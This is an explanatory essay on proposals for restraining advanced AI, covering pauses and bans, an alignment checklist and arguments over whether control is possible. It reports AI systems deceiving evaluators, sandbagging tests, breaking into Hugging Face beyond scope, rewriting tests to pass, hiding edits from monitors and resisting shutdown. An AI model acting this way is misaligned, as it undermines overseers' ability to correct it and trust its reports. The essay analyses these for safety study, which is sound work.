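# Proposals that ask humanity to accept costs or constraints in exchange for good outcomes from advanced AI

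## What these proposals ask people to give up

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring very large benefits, but many researchers think it may also kill or permanently disempower humanity. To make a good outcome more likely, various proposals would have people wait longer for the technology, make do with weaker versions of it, let inspectors into places that are now private, or hand over some of the control that humans have over their own affairs. The proposals range from delaying one product by a few weeks to a worldwide ban with no end date. Their proponents disagree about a great deal, but they all believe that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably safe.

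The loss comes first and is close to certain, such as a medicine arriving two years late or a company losing revenue. In return, people get a lower catastrophe probability, meaning the chance that launching a given AI at a given time kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Nobody can observe that probability. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting two years lowers it from 10 percent to 8 percent. In 90 cases out of 100 the launch would have gone well anyway, in 8 the catastrophe happens despite the wait, and in 2 the wait prevents it. People living afterwards could not tell whether the wait had prevented a catastrophe. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much people lose by it and how heavily one weighs extinction against that loss.

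The sacrifice can include lives as well as money. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assume that superintelligent machines will arrive and ask what would follow for policy. They reason that such machines might soon make human lifespan independent of ageing, so people who care a lot about their own or their family's survival have reason to want the machines early enough to benefit.

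### Terms

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on data. According to Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, developers usually train a language model on an enormous body of text, then either train it a little more for one task or simply give it written instructions. Running a model means using it once it exists. A halt to training leaves everybody with the models they already have, while a halt to running models takes away tools that people use today. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that a system that was expensive to develop could still be cheap to copy, which makes it easier to intervene before training is complete.

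Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. For decades the compute behind the leading systems doubled about every two years. Burden et al. report that growth sped up in the early 2010s. They give a doubling time of 3.4 months in their text, but the data they plot show 5.7 months, slowing to 9.9 after about 2015. At any of these rates, the largest training runs became big industrial undertakings, which are easier to regulate than ideas in a researcher's head. But algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit written in FLOP permits more capable systems every year.

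A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is more common in older writing. Sotala and Yampolskiy define it as a system at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. This could shorten the time between a frontier model and a superintelligence, and so the time in which anybody could still impose a restriction. Sotala and Yampolskiy use simple arithmetic to show why the change might come as a surprise. If human labour is the bottleneck in AI research, halving the human share of the work at most doubles its speed, which looks harmless, but cutting that share to one percent could make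 the work nearly a hundred times faster.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, including in situations nobody tested. Burden et al. define an aligned system slightly differently, as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Both definitions leave open whose intentions count. For example, an AI that faithfully served one general would be aligned with him, but other people might have good reason to fear it.

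### Four kinds of sacrifice

Of these sacrifices, time gets the most public attention. A pause halts some defined AI work for a stated time or until a condition is met. The 2023 open letter asked for six months. A conditional prohibition is a ban that lifts only when a stated condition is met, such as the scientific consensus on safety that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence demands. Pacing, which Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic has advocated, means slowing capability progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

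Other proposals limit what AI systems can do, without delaying their development. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by building a safer system instead of the most capable one. One such proposal is the "Oracle AI", a general AI that only answers questions. Its owner gives up whatever the system could have achieved by acting on its own, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that owners would accept this for long. They cite high-frequency trading, where programs trade within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a human to approve each trade would lose to its competitors.

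These proposals can also reduce liberty and sovereignty. Individuals may lose privacy or the freedom to do certain research, and states may lose the right to keep foreigners away from their secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman for limiting these losses, in which machine inspectors would have unlimited access to a country's facilities but could report only treaty violations. A government that accepted them would still have to trust a machine inside its most secret buildings.

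The most unusual proposals ask people to give up authority or resources. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about what AI systems want and more about whether those systems will respect property law. Humanity might then keep a small fraction of the world's wealth and let the machines have the rest, much as retired people keep their savings after they stop working. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with the history of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. In principle, some wage would have kept them all in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. Unlike a pause, which people can end if they come to regret it, this kind of sacrifice may be irreversible, because people may have no way to take back power from machines that no longer need them.

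In practice, proposals that ask for one kind of sacrifice often require others too. On paper, a worldwide pause sacrifices only time, but checking that everyone complies would also require people to give up some liberty and countries to give up some sovereignty.

### From Good's proviso to the 2014 survey

Calls to give up dangerous machines go back at least to 1863, when, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the writer Samuel Butler wanted "war to the death" proclaimed upon machines before they could destroy humanity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1959) foresaw an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and considered it important "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1965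 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and called it the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo observes that people who quote this passage usually drop the proviso. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Together, the two sentences put Good nearly opposite today's advocates of restraint. He thought delay was the danger, and he expected the machine to tell people how to control it. But a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already under a fair amount of control, so the proviso assumes much of what it is meant to secure. Later proposals for restraint start from this problem.

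In an essay for Wired (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for "relinquishment", which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He expected computing power to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and he worried as much about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because the products of all three might copy themselves. He ruled out moving into space because it would abandon most people and the danger might follow the rest. He also ruled out defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the things they were built to stop.

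Joy acknowledged that verifying relinquishment would require a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and he predicted strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. As evidence that relinquishment can work, he cited the United States, which gave up biological weapons unilaterally after concluding that they were hard to create and easy for others to duplicate, and the 1972 and 1993 conventions that banned biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is weaker than he needed because those treaties left peaceful biology and chemistry alone, and Joy himself conceded that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. He also held that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, which makes AI a bad case for relinquishment by his own standard.

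The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Still, the two positions overlapped, since according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", a ban on some dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continues.

By December 2014, there were enough proposals to need classifying. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, first published that month, groups them by where the protection comes from. Societal proposals change what people and institutions do, external constraints restrict an AGI from outside, and internal constraints build safety into its design. The table lists these classes alongside the kinds of sacrifice described above.

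| Class in the survey | Examples | What people would give up (not part of the survey) | Verdict in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal: do nothing | Wait, because AGI is distant or harmless | Nothing now | Needs more confidence than anyone can justify |
| Societal: integrate AGIs with society | Property law, taxation, fostering good values | Resources, some authority | Works only with safe AGIs and a gradual rise in their power |
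| Societal: regulate research | Review boards, safety funding, mass surveillance | Time, liberty, sovereignty | Generally supportive; many practical hurdles |
| Societal: enhance humans | Running human minds on computers | Hard to place; perhaps some human values | Might buy time; probably not sufficient |
| Societal: relinquish the technology | Outlaw AGI, restrict hardware | Time without limit, capability, liberty | Not viable |
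| External constraints | Confinement, resetting, AGIs that police each other | Capability | Useful for limited systems, unsafe to rely on for superhuman ones |
| Internal constraints | Oracle AI, learning human values | Capability, in some designs | Holds the most promising long-term approaches |

Overall the survey favoured funding research into safe AGI as the primary solution. It rejected relinquishment, and opponents of a ban can still cite its reasoning. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that there is no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had cited China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, but they reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. These reversals are evidence against a permanent ban, but much weaker evidence against one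 meant to last only until somebody solves the safety problem.

The survey includes some temporary measures, mostly under regulation, which it supports. One is a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit dangerous research once a body of experts agreed that there was a reasonable level of concern. Another is Bostrom's "differential technological progress", which holds back dangerous technologies and speeds up those that reduce the danger. This is close to what people now call pacing. Under relinquishment, the survey also mentions a ban on AGI that would last until "appropriate solutions" existed, though the conflict to be solved was between human and robot values.

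### What a judge has to answer

Anyone deciding on such a proposal faces six questions. They are best answered in order, because a bad enough answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Is the problem unsolved? If a good method of alignment exists, or will exist before anyone needs it, the sacrifice is wasted. Burden et al. called the problem open and unsolved in 2023, and a judge has to ask whether that still holds.

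2. What exactly is forbidden or surrendered? "Stop AI" could mean a halt to training above some amount of compute, to the release of new models, or to research itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the objection that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI, so a loosely worded ban may catch harmless work and miss the dangerous kind.

3. What does it cost, and whom? The people who pay are often not the people who benefit. Somebody with a fatal illness may lose everything through a ten-year delay, while a person born a century later gains from the added safety and gives up nothing.

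4. What does it buy? For a delay, the answer turns on the rate of safety progress, the proportion by which the catastrophe probability falls for each year of waiting. If that rate is zero, a longer wait buys no lasting safety. It only postpones the danger.

5. Will it hold? Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, and that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues add that in a race to be first, developers become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing controls, or controls that hamper performance. The pressure to defect would thus be strongest when restraint mattered most.

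6. When does it end? Every restriction short of a permanent one needs an exit condition, the test that must be passed before it lifts. If the test is too easy the restriction protects nobody, and if no system could ever pass it the proposal is a permanent ban, with a permanent ban's costs. It also matters who marks the test, since a developer that wants to launch and a regulator that fears blame may read the same evidence differently.

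## Listing what alignment would have to achieve

Nobody can tell whether alignment is solved without first knowing what a solution would have to do. Three accounts of the field cover most of the answer. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, survey the technical research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sum up the evidence for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. MIRI's *The Problem* argues for halting work on superintelligence. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has spent two decades on the technical side of the question. Together the three yield a checklist of seven requirements:

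1. State the right goal.
2. Get training to instil that goal, and not a proxy for it.
3. Make the goal carry over to situations nobody tested.
4. Oversee work that humans cannot check.
5. Detect a system that behaves well only when observed.
6. Make the system accept correction, including shutdown.
7. Keep all of this through recursive self-improvement.

A developer may meet some of these requirements and fail others, so a claim of progress on alignment is hard to judge without knowing which ones it concerns.

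### Putting the right goal into a system

Training requires a score, but developers usually cannot measure what they want, such as a truthful and useful answer, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method for shaping language models, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people would rate highly. An answer can be rated highly without being good, however. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

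People's choices can mislead a system that learns from them. Ji and colleagues give the example of a safe action that is always worth 1 and a gamble that is worth 10 in 40 percent of cases and nothing in the rest. People who see one outcome of each and pick the better one will prefer the safe action 60 percent of the time, although the gamble is worth 4 on average. A system that learns from these choices will learn to take the safe action, which is worth a quarter as much. Ji and colleagues also report that more capable agents exploit a badly specified reward more, so a goal specified well enough for one model may not be for its successor.

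A developer would meet this requirement by stating a goal that a system could pursue with far more ingenuity than any human without doing anything its developers object to. MIRI doubts that people can state such a goal, since they cannot predict what strategies a superintelligence will think of. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that the goal has to be fixed in advance, because after a bad outcome almost anything can be called unintended. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have done what its developers wanted, but if transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone judging in hindsight could call the system misaligned.

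Even if developers could state a goal perfectly, they would still have to train a model to pursue it. Training rewards what a model does, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour on the training data. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured passing on genes and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy is limited because developers can inspect a model and adjust its training partway through, which nobody did during human evolution.

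A system can also understand what people intend and do something else. In July 2026, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as writing that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so the agents should continue. To show that they have instilled a goal, developers would need a way to look inside the trained system and confirm what it is pursuing. Failing that, they would need to watch it in situations where the intended goal and each likely proxy would lead to different behavior.

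In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still play the new levels skillfully, but it did not pursue the intended goal. Ji and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the reward is perfect, because during training the agent earned the same points whether it was pursuing the coin or the location.

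For a superintelligence, the most important difference between training and use is that it may be able to seize power once in use, and nobody can safely test what it would do with that chance. MIRI compares the problem to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Developers would therefore have to get many things right on the "first critical try", whereas today they improve models by letting them fail and trying again.

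Generalisation also has to be very reliable, because people use these systems so much. A system that makes one serious mistake per million actions would, at ten million actions a day, make ten a day on average. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. The equivalent for AI would be a failure rate low enough for the stakes, with evidence that it holds under conditions unlike those in training. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of this kind.

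### Checking what the system does

RLHF depends on people recognising good outputs, which is already hard in some cases. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. If a model says a doctor might prescribe her a blood thinner, even an experienced doctor needs time to judge the advice. A superintelligence could propose a drug or an economic policy whose consequences no human could follow.

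*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two approaches to this problem. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor. It relies mostly on checking an answer being easier than producing one. For example, the supervisor might break a task into pieces small enough to check, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, in the hope that the strong model learns the intention behind those judgements without their mistakes.

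AI systems could do some of the checking, but their work would also need to be checked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research would probably produce compelling work with undetected systematic errors, even if they were not trying to sabotage anything. The errors might lie in a single result or arise from combining many related results into one overall judgement. To measure oversight, the paper suggests giving non-experts an oversight method and seeing how much closer it brings them to experts' verdicts. It also suggests setting an agent research problems that people solved only after its training data ended. Passing both tests would justify some trust in a method on problems that experts can settle, but trusting it on problems beyond every expert would still be an extrapolation.

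A worse possibility is that the system behaves well because somebody is checking. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a misaligned system misleads its supervisors into thinking it does what they want. This doesn't require much intelligence. Ji and colleagues mention an experiment in which evolving programs came to distinguish evaluation from training and reproduced more slowly during evaluation. Language models have since shown more elaborate versions. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model, in its written reasoning during evaluations, mentioned that the task might be a test. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

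This is hard to rule out with behavioural tests, because passing more of them adds little evidence once a system can recognise them. Developers would need evidence that does not depend on the system's behaviour under test, such as a reliable reading of its internal workings. They could test any such method fairly by training some models to hide a goal, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking inspectors to pick them out. Making such models is feasible. According to MIRI, researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, and the model did not reveal them during evaluations.

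### Keeping the system correctable

If a system has a slightly wrong goal but lets people change it, they can try again. Researchers call this property corrigibility, which Ji and colleagues define as not resisting shutdown or changes to the system's objective. MIRI argues that it will not come naturally. Suppose a system steers towards some long-term outcome and can foresee what people will do. Giving it a different goal would make that outcome less likely, so a system that is good at bringing the outcome about will act to prevent the change. It will resist being switched off for the same reason, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

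The concern that an AI would resist shutdown applies only to a system that persistently pursues long-term outcomes, and developers might try to avoid building one. Bengio and colleagues mention research into systems that make predictions without acting as agents. MIRI replies that companies will build in persistence because it makes an AI useful for long and complex work. A developer would meet the alignment requirement if the system let people shut it down or change its goal even when it could have stopped them and calculated that it should. A chatbot that accepts being switched off is weak evidence of this, because it had no way to prevent the shutdown.

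Recursive self-improvement makes every other requirement harder to meet, because each new generation of systems needs its own goal, training and checks. If each hand-over from one generation to the next had an independent 99 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survived fifty hand-overs would be about 60 percent. In reality the hand-overs would not be independent. The odds could be better, because a well-aligned generation might catch its successor's faults, or worse, because a badly aligned one might pass on its own.

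MIRI's argument about resistance to change implies that a system with a good goal would have the same reason as one with a bad goal to make sure its successors shared it. However, it would need to know how to put a goal into a successor, a problem humans have not solved. In 2023, OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and giving it vast amounts of compute to work on the rest of the problem, a plan Ji and colleagues describe under the name "superalignment". MIRI rejects as unsound any plan to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs. Developers could claim to meet this requirement only if each generation passed all the other tests and was not judged solely by the generation before it.

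### A coding agent that alters its tests

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty software. Each task comes with tests, short programs that check whether the repaired software gives the right results, and the agent earns a reward when all of them pass. On a difficult task, the agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass. It gets the reward, and training makes it more likely to do the same again. Ji and colleagues call this reward tampering, a special case of reward hacking in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward.

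The developers failed to state the right goal, because they wanted working software but rewarded passing tests. If they lock the test file, the agent might still write software that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without doing any real work.

It is harder to say whether training instilled the goal. In one sense training worked very well, since the agent learned to get what the developers were rewarding. But it may have learned any of several goals, such as "repair the software unless that is difficult" or "make the checker report success". These goals lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks but very different behaviour elsewhere. Asked to reduce the number of accidents in a factory, an agent with the second goal might delete the accident reports. The developers cannot know whether the trick generalises until they give the agent other kinds of work.

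Humans can still oversee the agent, at least for now. Anyone who opens the test file can see the change, though they might miss it among a million lines of new code. The developers can also correct the agent, which does nothing to stop them from restoring the tests and retraining it.

Fixing one item on the checklist can undermine another. The developers can detect altered tests as long as the agent makes its edits openly, but punishing it for the edits they find could change that. The agent may learn either to stop or to hide its edits better. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising this kind of behaviour can result in models that evade monitoring instead of doing what their developers intended.

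Self-improvement becomes relevant only when the company lets the agent write the tests for the next agent. Tests that check nothing would then shape its successor, and a fault that began as a nuisance in one product would pass to later agents.

### How the surveys divide the problem

MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is picking the right goal, and inner alignment is getting a superintelligence to have any particular goal. MIRI considers both problems unsolved and inner alignment more fundamental, because the choice of goal matters only if people can instil the one they choose.

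Ji and colleagues report criticisms that people understand the two terms differently and that the division may create problems nobody needs to solve in order to succeed. The two are also hard to separate in practice. If a chatbot gives detailed answers to harmful questions, it may have learned the wrong lesson from a good reward, or the people rating it may have rewarded detail. Ji and colleagues therefore divide the field by what researchers do. "Forward alignment" means training the system, through feedback and preparation for unfamiliar conditions. "Backward alignment" means testing the result, governing its use and revising the requirements for the next round. They also list four qualities of an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

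Bengio and colleagues start from the accident that alignment should prevent, which is humans losing control of an AI system. For this to happen, the system must be capable enough, tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Alignment concerns the second of these conditions.

| | Ji and colleagues | MIRI | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
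| Stating the goal | Learning from feedback | Outer alignment | Goal misspecification |
| Instilling it | Feedback and distribution shift | Inner alignment | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Generalising | Learning under distribution shift | First critical try | Goal misgeneralisation, evaluation gap |
| Overseeing uncheckable work | Scalable oversight | Limits of RLHF | A research direction |
| Detecting staged good behaviour | Deceptive alignment, assurance | Deception in training and testing | Situational awareness, deception |
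| Accepting correction | Controllability | Resistance to new goals and shutdown | Responsiveness to human oversight |
| Surviving self-improvement | Automated alignment researcher | Speed of the feedback loop; little on whether goals survive | Automated AI research as an accelerant |
| Whose intentions count | Ethicality | Omitted | Balancing competing preferences |
| Misuse | On the boundary of alignment | Omitted | A separate category of risk |

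MIRI's two omissions follow from its main claim. If nobody can give a superintelligence a goal, it hardly matters whose goal they would choose. But if a ban ended as soon as researchers solved inner alignment, the question of whose goal to use would still be open. Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control also leaves something out. It covers systems that actively undermine human control but sets aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer control much. A well-aligned system could speed up that handover because it would be so reliable.

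### Why alignment is necessary but not enough

The argument that alignment is necessary depends on how powerful the system is. A misaligned chatbot with no access to money, machinery or other computers can do only limited damage, so on the three-factor account, denying a system dangerous opportunities can substitute for aligning it. MIRI argues that this works only if the system is useless. A superintelligence buried underground without a network connection would be harmless, but people build such systems to change the world and will give them the access they need. If so, anyone who wants a superintelligence to do anything important needs it to be aligned. The argument doesn't rule out a good future without superintelligence, which is what advocates of a ban have in mind.

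The case that alignment is not enough begins with the question of whose intentions the system serves. Bengio and colleagues say a system can handle disagreement by refusing controversial requests, following the median view in some group, or adapting to each user, but it cannot align equally with everyone. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but notes that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. He adds that widespread use of AI may change people's values, including those they use to judge the AI.

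Misuse is a different problem, because a system that is aligned with its user can still help a criminal. Training it to refuse harmful requests helps, but much of what helps a criminal is harmless in itself. Großmann describes a small hacking group facing a target built on unfamiliar software. An AI that explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts existing code may do nothing forbidden at any step and still make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

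Alignment could also make it easier to concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A general with an aligned superintelligence would instead have a servant that accepts his corrections, does not deceive him and keeps both properties through every upgrade. Everyone else might be worse off than if he had failed to align it, even if it met all seven requirements.

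Several aligned systems can also do harm together. Two systems serving rival states could fight a war as faithfully as human armies do. Groups of systems may also produce results that nobody asked for. High-frequency trading programs helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, when, according to Ji and colleagues, markets temporarily lost trillions in value within minutes. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and others, in which groups of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its model Claude achieved business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are good evidence that present safety training does not reliably carry over from one agent to a group, but much weaker evidence about agents that meet the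 whole checklist.

Some people reply that an aligned superintelligence would help to solve all of these problems. Good implied as much in his remark about the last invention. Such a system could find flaws in software before criminals do and work out treaties that rival states would both accept. It might also supply the machine inspectors that Shulman imagined. On this view, humanity does not have to settle its politics before launch, and trying to do so first delays the help. Advocates of restraint should take the reply seriously, because many political problems persist for lack of knowledge or trust, and a superintelligence might provide both.

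The reply works much less well where the people in charge do not want the problem solved. The general's superintelligence might give an excellent answer about how to share power fairly, but he would have to ask for it and then act on it. A superintelligence also cannot help with misuse of weaker systems before it exists. Defenders of the reply can avoid the first difficulty by defining alignment as alignment to humanity as a whole, or to what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Alignment in that sense comes close to guaranteeing a good outcome by definition. But the political problem then becomes part of the first item on the checklist, since somebody has to state that goal and persuade a developer who could have had an obedient machine to build this one instead.

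## Testing the claim that no adequate solution exists

People who call for a sacrifice usually start from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The strongest version of this claim is that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. A weaker version is that people could learn to control one but probably won't in time. The weakest is only that nobody has yet shown a method that works on systems more capable than humans. People who hold either of the stronger versions also agree that nobody has shown a working method, so the lack of one is often cited as if it proved that control is impossible.

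The difference affects how long a sacrifice would last. A conditional prohibition would be permanent if control is impossible, and would have to last for decades if control is decades away. If only a demonstration is missing, the prohibition could end as soon as somebody provides one.

### Is control impossible?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the best-known case for impossibility. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects that safety researchers assume the control problem is solvable, although nobody has proved it. He also argues that people cannot have both safety and control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit control", the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit control", it stops at the first safe place. Under "aligned control", it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives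 to a rest stop. Under "delegated control", it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because the exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" cannot follow the order, whatever it does. His objection to delegated control concerns an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had developed further. He thinks those improved people would differ so much from living ones that serving them would amount to replacing humanity. He argues that implicit and aligned control, which fall between these extremes, trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

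The paradox is sound, but it proves very little. A human servant could not follow that order either, and a machine that said the order made no sense would harm nobody. The argument about delegated control is stronger, because an AI that overruled people for their own good would take away something they value even if it never hurt them. But Yampolskiy tries to show only that people cannot have safety and control together "with 100% certainty". He grants that a system balanced between the two could be very beneficial and carry limited risk. To reject such a system, he has to add that partial safety is worthless where extinction is possible. That standard would rule out a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, even if it could prevent much larger dangers.

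In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider sets a similarly high bar by defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People rarely need full predictability. For example, anybody can predict that Stockfish, the top chess program, will beat them, even though nobody can predict its every move.

Other arguments for impossibility come from mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack. "Never harms a human" is such a property, so no program can examine every possible AI and correctly pick out the safe ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies the theorem to harmful machines and concludes that containment is impossible.

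*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the proof by imagining a perfect checker. Someone could then build an AI that runs a copy of the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the AI does something harmful, and if the verdict is "unsafe", the AI behaves perfectly. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

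However, this result is about all programs, and a developer needs to check only one. Despite Turing's result about programs in general, a programmer can write a program that counts to ten and prove that it stops. Melo and colleagues argue similarly that developers can build an endless variety of provably safe AI systems if they start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They also suggest a simple design for any AI that always finishes its work, in which a second program, the "judge", inspects each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default.

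The developer still has to write the judge. That is easy if a chatbot must never print a certain word, but harder tasks require the developer to state the right goal, which is an unsolved problem. Testing every input in advance is infeasible because a message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, can take about 10^301 forms. An agent that acts, observes the result and acts again might never finish, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps it can take, which would make it somewhat less capable.

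Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that somebody could in principle verify one fixed, finite system, but objects that a true AGI would keep rewriting itself. He argues that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only in a system that has stopped changing what it does. Supervision by a second AGI does not help, because the supervisor would need certifying too.

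But this result is again about all systems, so a designer could still build one that changes itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule. Such a system would have to reject many good changes because it could not prove them safe, and a rival without the rule would improve faster. The theorem therefore leaves checkable systems possible but limits how they can improve. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to saying this when he describes containment methods as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. This helps little with the systems that companies are building now, since nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network.

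*The Control Problem* asks whether long-term safe AGI is like flight, which seemed impossible until people managed it, or like perpetual motion. Physicists reject perpetual motion because of laws that apply to every machine, but nobody has found such a law against aligned AI. A proof that aligned AI is impossible could make restraint easier. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that such a proof would help people coordinate, since nobody wants to build an unaligned AI.

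### Is there enough time?

MIRI's researchers do not claim that alignment is impossible. In an essay for MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares alignment to the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built networks with a complicated function called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. They eventually switched to max(x, 0), which is much simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are still at the sigmoid stage and will have to make the first critical try with similarly flawed methods.

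His argument is therefore that careful developers have limited time. He expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He also doubts that experience with weak systems will reveal most of the problems. If about half of the problems appear before systems become capable enough to deliberately deceive their developers, the developers would have to solve the rest while being deceived.

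MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. This is a judgement, not a calculation. Whether it seems reasonable depends largely on whether one counts the steps to disaster or the steps to survival. Suppose disaster requires four things: somebody builds a superintelligence soon, it has the wrong goal, it gets a chance to take over, and nobody stops it. To reach 90 percent, each step has to be more than 97 percent likely given the ones before, which looks overconfident. But suppose survival requires developers to meet all seven requirements of alignment at the first attempt. If they have an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each, their chance of meeting them all is only 8 percent. Yudkowsky reasons in the second way, but people who expect a partial failure to leave time for repairs have good reason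 to prefer the first.

In one respect events have gone better than Yudkowsky expected. He expected deliberate deception from superintelligent systems, but in 2026 much weaker agents falsified records of their own work. When weaker systems deceive clumsily, researchers can study the deception while mistakes are still survivable. Yudkowsky answers that a problem patched in a weaker system may come back in a more capable one. The case for optimism therefore depends on whether today's fixes keep working as systems become more capable.

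### The case that developers can make the risk small

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also argues that carefully built systems could help defend people against carelessly built ones. He thinks the risk can never be zero, but the right choices can make it "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

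This is a good reply to anyone who treats 90 percent as fixed. It does much less to show that a solution exists, because nobody can yet look inside a model well enough to confirm its goals. Amodei also puts no number on "very small", and he wants the industry to slow down, which would make little sense if he thought present methods were good enough. As the head of an AI company, he has a large financial interest in the answer, so outsiders have good reason to check his evidence themselves.

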